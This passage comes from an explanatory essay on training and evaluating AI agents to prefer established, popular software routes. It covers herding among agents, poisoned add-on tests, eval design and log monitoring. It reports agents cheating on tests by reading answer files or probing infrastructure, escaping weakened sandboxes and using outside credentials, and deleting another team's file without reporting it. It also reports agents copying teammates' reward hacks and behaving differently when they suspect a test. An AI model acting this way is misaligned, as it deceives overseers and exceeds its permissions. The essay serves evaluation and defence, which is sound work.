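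His remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing what others chose. The majority of 21 independent tests would be wrong less than 3% of the time. A firm could try this with its own agents by hiding the download counts from some of them, but 21 copies of one model wouldn't be enough, because they tend to make the same errors.

Cascades are also easy to break. One new public result, no more accurate than any single firm's test, can be enough to lead the next firm to consider its own evidence again (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*). Firms that try a new route therefore help other firms by publishing their results, including failures.

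AI agents seem to herd more than people do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents running on 13 models choose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and others didn't. Seeing the counts moved the agents' recommendations away from their independent judgment about nine times as far as it had moved human listeners' in an earlier experiment, or about four times as far when the list was also sorted by popularity.

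The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than the song's appeal to agents who chose independently did. Human listeners partly corrected their early mistakes in 15 of 16 groups, but most of the models were much less reliable at this.

The comparison with people is rough because the people heard music and the agents read words. Stronger models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were listed in order of popularity, so the newest models may herd even less. Letting each agent examine 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding. An agent choosing an add-on could similarly inspect more candidates before it looks at any popularity counts.

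### Why copying stops paying when everyone does it

Even a good choice goes out of date. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species in which some animals learn from the environment, at some risk to themselves, and the rest copy a member of the previous generation. A rat that samples new foods is sometimes poisoned, while one that copies its elders is safer but eats a narrower diet.

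Suppose that knowing the best route is worth 1 more than guessing, and that checking for oneself costs 0.3. Each month there is a chance u of 10% that conditions change and old knowledge becomes no better than a guess. If a share p of agents copy somebody at random from the month before, copying is worth

(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

| Share of agents that copy | Value to a copier | Value to a checker | Average |
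|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All | 0 | – | 0 |

Copying works better than checking while few agents copy, because most of the agents worth copying have checked recently. More agents therefore copy, until 74% do and copying works no better than checking. The average is then 0.70, the same as if nobody copied. This is Rogers' result, and it contradicts the common assumption that learning from others must leave a population better off.

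A firm that controls its agents can do better than this equilibrium. It can hold the copying share near half, which raises the average to 0.76. It can also record which agents checked a route and when. If every copier followed an agent that had checked the month before, each would get 0.90 no matter how many copiers there were, so a few checkers could serve a whole fleet. However, the model doesn't include an adversary, who can time a change in conditions, such as a hijack, for just after the last check.

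### Unusual results from ordinary actions

Another objection is that an agent that stays close to what people do won't cure Alzheimer's disease, because nobody has yet cured it. For example, if a laboratory's staff would find a cure once in a billion attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer would find it at most once in 100 million.

The usual reply is that new ideas can come from ordinary, permitted actions. A mathematician who finds a new proof reads papers, writes notes and runs programs, as thousands of others do. A developer can require an agent to use established routes when it installs software, pays people or sends data, without restricting what it writes or calculates.

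Accepting this reply means losing some protection, because a long series of ordinary steps can lead to a plan that no person would have made. Somebody then has to examine the plan before anyone acts on it. Some achievements also need an unusual action at the end, such as giving a new drug to its first patient. Medicine has an established procedure for this step, which includes laboratory tests, informed consent and small starting doses.

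Mathematics in 2026 is the best case for letting agents take new routes. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

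The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks.

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
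4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Nobody had to trust, or even understand, how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, and a failed attempt would have wasted computing time but harmed nobody. Under these conditions, trying a new method of proof carries little risk, so an agent has little reason to prefer established ones. People have made good use of this freedom. OpenAI released several hundred new results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

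The checks themselves still need care. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that somebody can redefine basic terms in Lean and "prove" something that only looks like a famous theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found unusually many bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that people worried an agent might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unasked, but built a checker that was itself proved correct, and the community used that checker on the Riemann proof. Lean code can also run programs while it compiles, so it is best to check a stranger's proof on an isolated machine.

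A calendar add-on has no equivalent check. A test can show that the client's message arrived, but it can't show that the add-on will never copy the client list.

### A procedure for exceptions

The differences between a proof and an add-on suggest that, before an agent leaves an established route, it should consider whether it can undo the action, how much it could lose, whether it can check the result, and whether it can try the new route in isolation. It could consider them in this order.

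1. If the person in charge has forbidden the new route, don't use it. Report that it might be better.
2. If the established route does the job almost as well, use that.
3. If a trial can run without real data, passwords or money, try the new route there and check the result.
4. If the trial passes and the worst remaining loss is small or easy to reverse, go ahead, within a limit that a person set beforehand.
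5. If the possible loss is larger, ask a person and include the results of the trial.
6. If nobody can answer in time, decline, leave everything in a safe state and say what remains to be done.

Steps 4 to 6 also apply when no isolated trial is possible.

| New route | Can the agent undo it? | Worst loss | Can it check the result? | Can it isolate a trial? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new method of proof | Yes | Computing time | Yes, fully | Yes | Try it |
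| An unfamiliar calendar add-on | Not if it steals data | The client list | Only partly | Yes, with invented clients | Try it, then ask |
| A $50 order from a new supplier | No | $50 | On delivery | The order is the trial | Buy, within the limit |
| A $10,000 advance to the same supplier | No | $10,000 | Only after paying | No | Ask |
| Deleting and rebuilding a live system | No | The whole service | Only afterwards | On a copy | Ask, and decline if nobody answers |

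The test machine must actually be isolated, unlike those in Anthropic's hacking tests. Someone other than the agent should confirm that it can't reach anything valuable. Only one agent in a fleet should run the trial, so that a bad route can't harm them all at once.

### What a question costs

The formal designs that let an agent defer to a mentor treat the mentor's time as free. Suppose instead that each question takes $10 of a person's time, and that the person recognises 80% of malicious add-ons. A stolen client list costs the firm $10,000. If the chance that an add-on is malicious is p, asking before installing it avoids an average loss of

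p × 0.8 × $10,000.

A question costs $10 and avoids a larger expected loss when p is above 0.125%, or one in 800. On an ordinary day, the popular add-on has a risk of 0.046%, so a question about it avoids an expected loss of only $3.68.

Asking a person is much better value when the agent does it only after a good warning. Over 10,000 installations, asking every time would cost $100,000 and avoid about $37,000 in losses. If the agent asks only after a warning that appears for 90% of hijacked releases and 1% of clean ones, it asks about 104 times, which costs about $1,000 and avoids $33,000 in losses. Asking less often also keeps the person alert. Someone who gets hundreds of questions a day may start approving them unread. If they then catch only 10% of malicious add-ons, asking is worth the cost only when p is above 1%.

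The agent's training should reflect these costs. The rewards in the recipe for the calendar agent would train it to ask only when the risk is above about 1%. To make it ask at a risk of one in 800, the developer would have to raise the penalty for installing something malicious from −20 to about −160.

Asking a person isn't always the best alternative to going ahead. Suppose an unfamiliar add-on has a 5% chance of being malicious, and an isolated trial costs $20 and catches 60% of malicious add-ons. The trial and the person miss different malicious add-ons, so together they miss 8% of them. The table shows the average result for two values of the new add-on, compared with using the established route, or with leaving the job undone if there isn't one.

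| Choice | New add-on is worth $30 more | New add-on is worth $300 more |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the new add-on | $0 | $0 |
| Install it straight away | −$470 | −$200 |
| Try it in isolation first | −$191 | $71 |
| Ask a person first | −$81 | $178 |
| Try it, then ask | −$41 | $216 |

For a $30 improvement, the agent should decline without asking anyone. For a $300 improvement, it should run the trial and then ask. Installing the add-on straight away is a bad choice in both cases, even though the add-on is harmless 95% of the time. An improvement that will help many jobs can easily be worth $300, so the agent should collect such cases and raise them together.

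### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

These calculations depend on the agent knowing roughly how risky a route is, and its own confidence may be a poor guide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured the confidence of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on how many steps the agent had taken. Some agents were overconfident late in a task, but averaging over all the steps hid this.

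Even if an agent's confidence in each step is accurate, that isn't enough to calculate its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an agent is rightly 95% sure of each of ten steps. If the errors are independent, it completes all ten about 60% of the time. If the errors always happen together, it does so 95% of the time, and if they never coincide, only 50%. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a task were connected, so multiplying the steps' probabilities can give the wrong chance of success.

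The rules for when an agent should ask are safer if they rely on facts that a program can look up, such as a publisher the firm has never used, a fingerprint missing from the record, a first payment to a bank account, or a command that deletes data. A list of these triggers will miss some strange situations, so the agent should also ask when it is unsure. When a listed trigger applies, it should ask even if it is confident.

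### False emergencies

An adversary who knows the procedure will try to get the agent to skip the earlier checks and go straight to step 4. The easiest way is to invent an emergency. A message might say that attackers are exploiting a flaw and the agent must install a patch within ten minutes, or that a supplier will cancel an order unless the money reaches a new account by noon.

An exception for emergencies needs stronger evidence as it becomes better known, because attackers who learn that it works can send more false alarms. Suppose a firm has one real emergency of this kind a year and receives 12 false alarms, so only 8% of messages that claim an emergency are genuine. If an independent source confirms 95% of real emergencies and mistakenly confirms 1% of false ones, 89% of confirmed emergencies are genuine. If attackers send 100 false alarms a year instead, that figure falls to 49%.

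An adversary can also create a real emergency by disabling the established route, for example by flooding the package registry with traffic. This could work well against agents like those in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which often ran a harmful program when they had no alternative.

Urgency is a good reason to telephone somebody instead of sending an email, but it doesn't make an unknown add-on safer. The firm should decide in advance what the agent may do alone in an emergency, and limit this to actions it can easily reverse, such as pausing outgoing messages, switching off the affected add-on or returning to the last working version. If the calendar add-on fails at midnight and nobody answers, the agent can hold the messages until morning. If a client has to know before then, the agent can send that one message by ordinary email.

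## Checking the preference and its effects

A firm that has trained its calendar agent to favour established add-ons still needs to check whether the training worked. The agent may not prefer established routes, or it may prefer them for a bad reason, such as a high download count. Even if it prefers them for good reasons, attacks may cause as much harm as before because attackers have moved to the popular routes. No single score can distinguish these cases, so the firm needs several tests and records of the agent's real work.

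### Four conditions

In the core test, the developer gives the agent an ordinary job and two add-ons that can both do it, one popular and one unfamiliar. The developer plants malware in neither add-on, only the unfamiliar one, only the popular one, or both. The malware copies an invented client list to a server that the developer controls, so the harm is easy to count and nobody loses real data. Each infected add-on has a clue that a careful agent could find, such as a fingerprint that doesn't match the record.

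With 100 jobs in each condition, agents with simple habits would be harmed this often:

| Agent's habit | Neither poisoned | Only the unfamiliar one poisoned | Only the popular one poisoned | Both poisoned | Jobs done safely, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the popular add-on | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Always takes the unfamiliar one | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
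| Refuses every job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

An agent that checks the evidence starts with the popular add-on, switches to the other if only the popular one is poisoned, and declines or asks if both are. The developer should count the jobs completed safely, because an agent that refuses every job also avoids poisoned add-ons. The agent's choices when neither add-on is poisoned show whether it prefers established routes.

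The task instructions shouldn't mention security. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes what a model tends to do from what it can do, and the two can differ widely here. The coding agents in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* followed installation guides that the same models could recognise as malicious when asked to check.

Adding up the harm across the four conditions would be misleading because the conditions aren't equally common outside the test. The first three agents in the table each have 200 harmed jobs, which makes preferring popular add-ons look no better than flipping a coin. In the earlier comparison, though, the risk per use was 0.046% for a busy route and 3.3% for a quiet one. At those rates, if the two add-ons are poisoned independently, 100,000 ordinary jobs would include about 3,300 in which only the unfamiliar add-on is poisoned, 44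 in which only the popular one is, and one or two in which both are. The agent that always takes the popular add-on would be harmed 46 times, and the coin-flipper about 1,670 times.

A crude preference can therefore prevent most of the harm, and a poor attempt to improve on it can do more harm. Suppose an agent detects 90% of hijacked favourites but also raises a false alarm about 2% of clean ones, and after any alarm it installs the unfamiliar add-on without checking it. It would be harmed about 72 times in 100,000 jobs, more often than the agent that never checks anything. The checks would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.2%. The developer should count needless switches as carefully as missed hijacks, and should train the agent to check the alternative too.

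### How many runs are enough

By the rule of three, 100 runs without harm when only the popular add-on is hijacked support a harm rate below 3% in that condition. If such hijacks affect 0.046% of jobs, they would then harm at most about one job in 72,000. Supporting the same limit by testing ordinary jobs would take about 217,000 runs without harm. However, the estimate from 100 runs covers only hijacks that resemble the ones in the test.

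One hundred runs are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1.2%. That takes about 250 runs in which the agent's preferred route is uncompromised and the agent never switches away from it needlessly.

Each run should also be a different job. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, 125 runs made by repeating 25 scenarios five times provide only 25 tests, and the limit is about 12% rather than 2.4%. The scenarios should not resemble the training material too closely, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits.

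### Swapping the labels

An agent can pass the four-condition test by using a difference the developer left in by accident, such as a newer date on every harmful version. To find out what the agent relies on, the developer can keep the code the same and change one fact at a time. The add-ons should be harmless, with invented names so that the model can't choose from memory.

1. Give add-on X the higher download count. Give add-on Y a matching fingerprint and a link from the calendar company's help pages, and let X lack both.
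2. Swap the download counts and leave everything else alone. An agent that relies on the evidence chooses Y both times, while one that follows popularity moves from X to Y.
3. Restore the counts, then swap the fingerprint results and the links. An agent that relies on the evidence now moves to X.
4. Repeat all of this with the add-ons in the opposite order, because list position alone can decide the choice.

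If the agent picks X in 80% of runs when X has the higher count and in 30% when Y does, moving the higher count from Y to X raises X's selection rate by 50 percentage points. That might be tolerable if the add-ons were otherwise the same, but not when one fails a fingerprint check. A price-equivalent audit like the one by Buecheler and colleagues can show how much other value the agent gives up for the label.

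One swap should involve the record of harm. For example, the agent could see that 40 other agents have used an add-on and that two of them reported stolen data. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents worked on tasks while seeing a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When only the label on the cheat was changed, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. Cheating isn't the same as choosing an add-on, but an agent that copies a teammate's rejected submission may also choose an add-on that others have reported as harmful.

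The agent's stated reasons can't replace these swaps. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in a hacking exercise, then took those actions anyway.

### Jobs that no established route can do

The tests so far could reward an agent for being timid, so some jobs should be impossible by the established route. For example, the popular add-on might handle only 500 clients when the firm has 5,000, while a little-known but well-documented add-on handles them all. In other jobs, no add-on should work, and the agent should report the problem.

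A completed task counts as a success only if the agent completed it in a permitted way. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 41.5% across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Without those passes, the rate was 26.1%. A route preference that stopped an agent from cheating could therefore look like a large loss of ability even if the agent solved as many tasks honestly as before.

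Forbidding the shortcut reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the harshest instructions Kouremetis tried. However, four models cheated more under an instruction not to, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A developer who blocks one shortcut should check whether agents use others more.

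The test should also record how long jobs take and how many questions the agent asks. Suppose training leaves the success rate about the same but makes the agent ask a person four extra questions per 100 jobs. At $10 a question, a firm with 10,000 jobs a month would pay $4,000 a month for the extra questions. That is worthwhile if the training prevents at least one $10,000 theft of a client list every two and a half months.

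### What current tests count

No public benchmark seems to run the four-condition test. The closest measurements record how often agents leave permitted routes, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something useful for the task outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

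A narrower count gives much lower figures. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports for the news site Help Net Security how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the earlier Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. A count of models reaching outside the sandbox would also include those that looked and then stopped.

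These rates also depend on how the developer sets up the agent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having a separate system check its actions before they ran. Such measures cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A developer who adds a reporting tool together with a route preference can't tell which improved the results, so it is better to test each alone.

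The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it covers models from more companies. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
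| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but small differences may not be. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

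The sandbox tests and Gray Swan's cheating benchmark measure whether an agent does only what somebody has permitted, not whether it prefers established routes. An agent could score 0% on both and still install a new add-on that impersonates a popular one, or a popular add-on that has been hijacked, because installing add-ons is allowed. The agent that deleted the shared file may well have used the most ordinary command for the job.

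Good behaviour on one kind of test doesn't imply good behaviour on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models, which cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, are among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in material they read. A developer could use the cheating and sandbox tests to check whether a route preference has bad side effects, such as making an agent break a rule to reach the familiar tool.

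### When the agent suspects a test

All these tests rely on the agent acting as it would at work, which is becoming harder to assume. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

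Suspicion can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers weakened internal features of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspicion.

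It can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent had to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and the true purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

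A calendar agent might skip the fingerprint check if it thinks it is being tested on speed, or check everything twice if it thinks it is being tested on security. The developer can measure this by running three versions of the four-condition test, telling the agent nothing about the test's purpose in the first, the true purpose in the second, and a false purpose, such as speed, in the third. Suppose the agent installs a hijacked favourite in 4% of runs when told nothing, 1% when told the true purpose and 15% when told the false one. The 4% then depends on what the agent guesses the purpose to be, and the developer shouldn't expect the same figure in real work.

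Poisoned routes are especially likely to make an agent suspect a test. In an online discussion of OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant explained that models start to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This happens in real use too. A hijacked add-on is that kind of surprise, so an agent that becomes careless whenever it suspects a test may become careless during a real attack. The Claude models that broke into real companies had explained away the evidence that their targets were real. The developer should therefore count harm the same way whether or not the agent thought the job was a simulation.

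The method under discussion makes tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations, keeps the beginning of each, and has a new model continue from there. A firm could do something similar with last month's calendar requests by replaying them against a copy of its systems and a saved copy of the registry, with a hijacked version planted in some of the replays. The model may still recognize the test from the planted version. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even a measure of how strongly a model suspects it is being tested has to be validated with data from real use.

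Independent testers rarely have such data because companies usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in another post on the same blog. But a firm that runs its own calendar agents has their logs.

### Records of real work

Logs can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. A firm could likewise turn every bad installation by its agents into a new test scenario.

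METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that routine monitoring could have caught every case in its collection, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. However, an agent that had done so would also have been less likely to end up in the collection. The system should log installed versions, fingerprints and network connections itself, rather than rely on the agent's own report.

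A search of the logs can miss incidents. Anthropic first looked for break-ins by its models with an AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the later search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A firm can use the same two steps, with a quick filter for uncommon packages or unknown destinations and a closer review of the matches.

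The firm should also estimate what its search misses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses an AI monitor to find cheating. It checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a firm plants 100 known cases in its logs and its search finds 80 of them along with 40 real cases, there were probably about 50 real cases in total. This estimate will be too low if real cases are harder to spot than planted ones.

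Three figures are worth tracking for a route preference: the share of jobs done by uncommon routes, the harm on each kind of route, and how often copies of the agent make the same choice. The last is the chance that two jobs picked at random used the same version, calculated by squaring each version's share of jobs and adding the results. Here is an invented example set in a large company.

| | Before training | After training |
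|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Done with the most popular version | 60% | 92% |
| Done with its established rival | 28% | 5% |
| Done with an uncommon add-on | 12% | 3% |
| Harm on established routes | 90 jobs (0.05%) | 100 jobs (0.05%) |
| Harm on the uncommon route | 240 jobs (1%) | 120 jobs (2%) |
| Total harm | 330 jobs | 220 jobs |
| Chance that two jobs used the same version | 45% | 85% |

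Total harm has fallen by a third, although the uncommon route now looks twice as dangerous, probably because agents now use it only for unusual jobs, which were always riskier. A single hijack could now affect 92% of the company's jobs, up from 60%. The company could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by dividing the work more evenly between the two established versions, provided they don't depend on the same components.

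Agents can also come to agree more after training if they see each other's work. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company whose agents share notes should therefore monitor whether one agent's unusual choice spreads to others.

Comparing last month with this month can't show that training caused the improvement, because attackers may have been less active. It is better to run the old and new agents side by side and assign each job to one of them at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% at the usual significance level, the company would need about 23,500 jobs for each agent.

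Hijacks of popular packages are too rare for most firms to learn much from their own losses. But whenever a registry withdraws a poisoned version, a firm can search its logs for agents that considered installing it. Some may have rejected it because of a clue, while others may have requested it and been stopped only by the waiting period. In the second case, the trained preference failed, even though the waiting period prevented any harm.

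### What the results should change

The developer should set the thresholds before seeing any results, and should check whether the results depend on what the agent thinks the test is for. If they do, the developer should fix the test before changing the preference.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent installs a hijacked favourite although a clue is visible | Weaken the pull of popularity and train the agent to check the clue |
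| Its choice follows the download count when the better evidence points the other way | Weaken the pull of popularity, and hide the count |
| It fails or gives up on jobs that need a lesser-known route, and harm hasn't fallen | Weaken |
| Nearly all copies use the same version | Weaken the preference for that version and add a second established route |
| It uses the favourite when that is clean, switches or asks when it isn't, and seldom raises false alarms | Keep |
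| Harm falls in a randomised comparison, and the cost in time and questions is smaller than the loss avoided | Keep |
| It often picks an unfamiliar add-on when both are clean and equally suitable | Strengthen |
| Most harm in the logs comes from uncommon routes where an established one would have done the job | Strengthen |
| False alarms send it to unfamiliar add-ons that it doesn't check | Strengthen the default, and have it ask instead of switching |
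| It breaks a rule when the established route is blocked | Keep the preference, tighten the controls outside the model and train it to stop and report |
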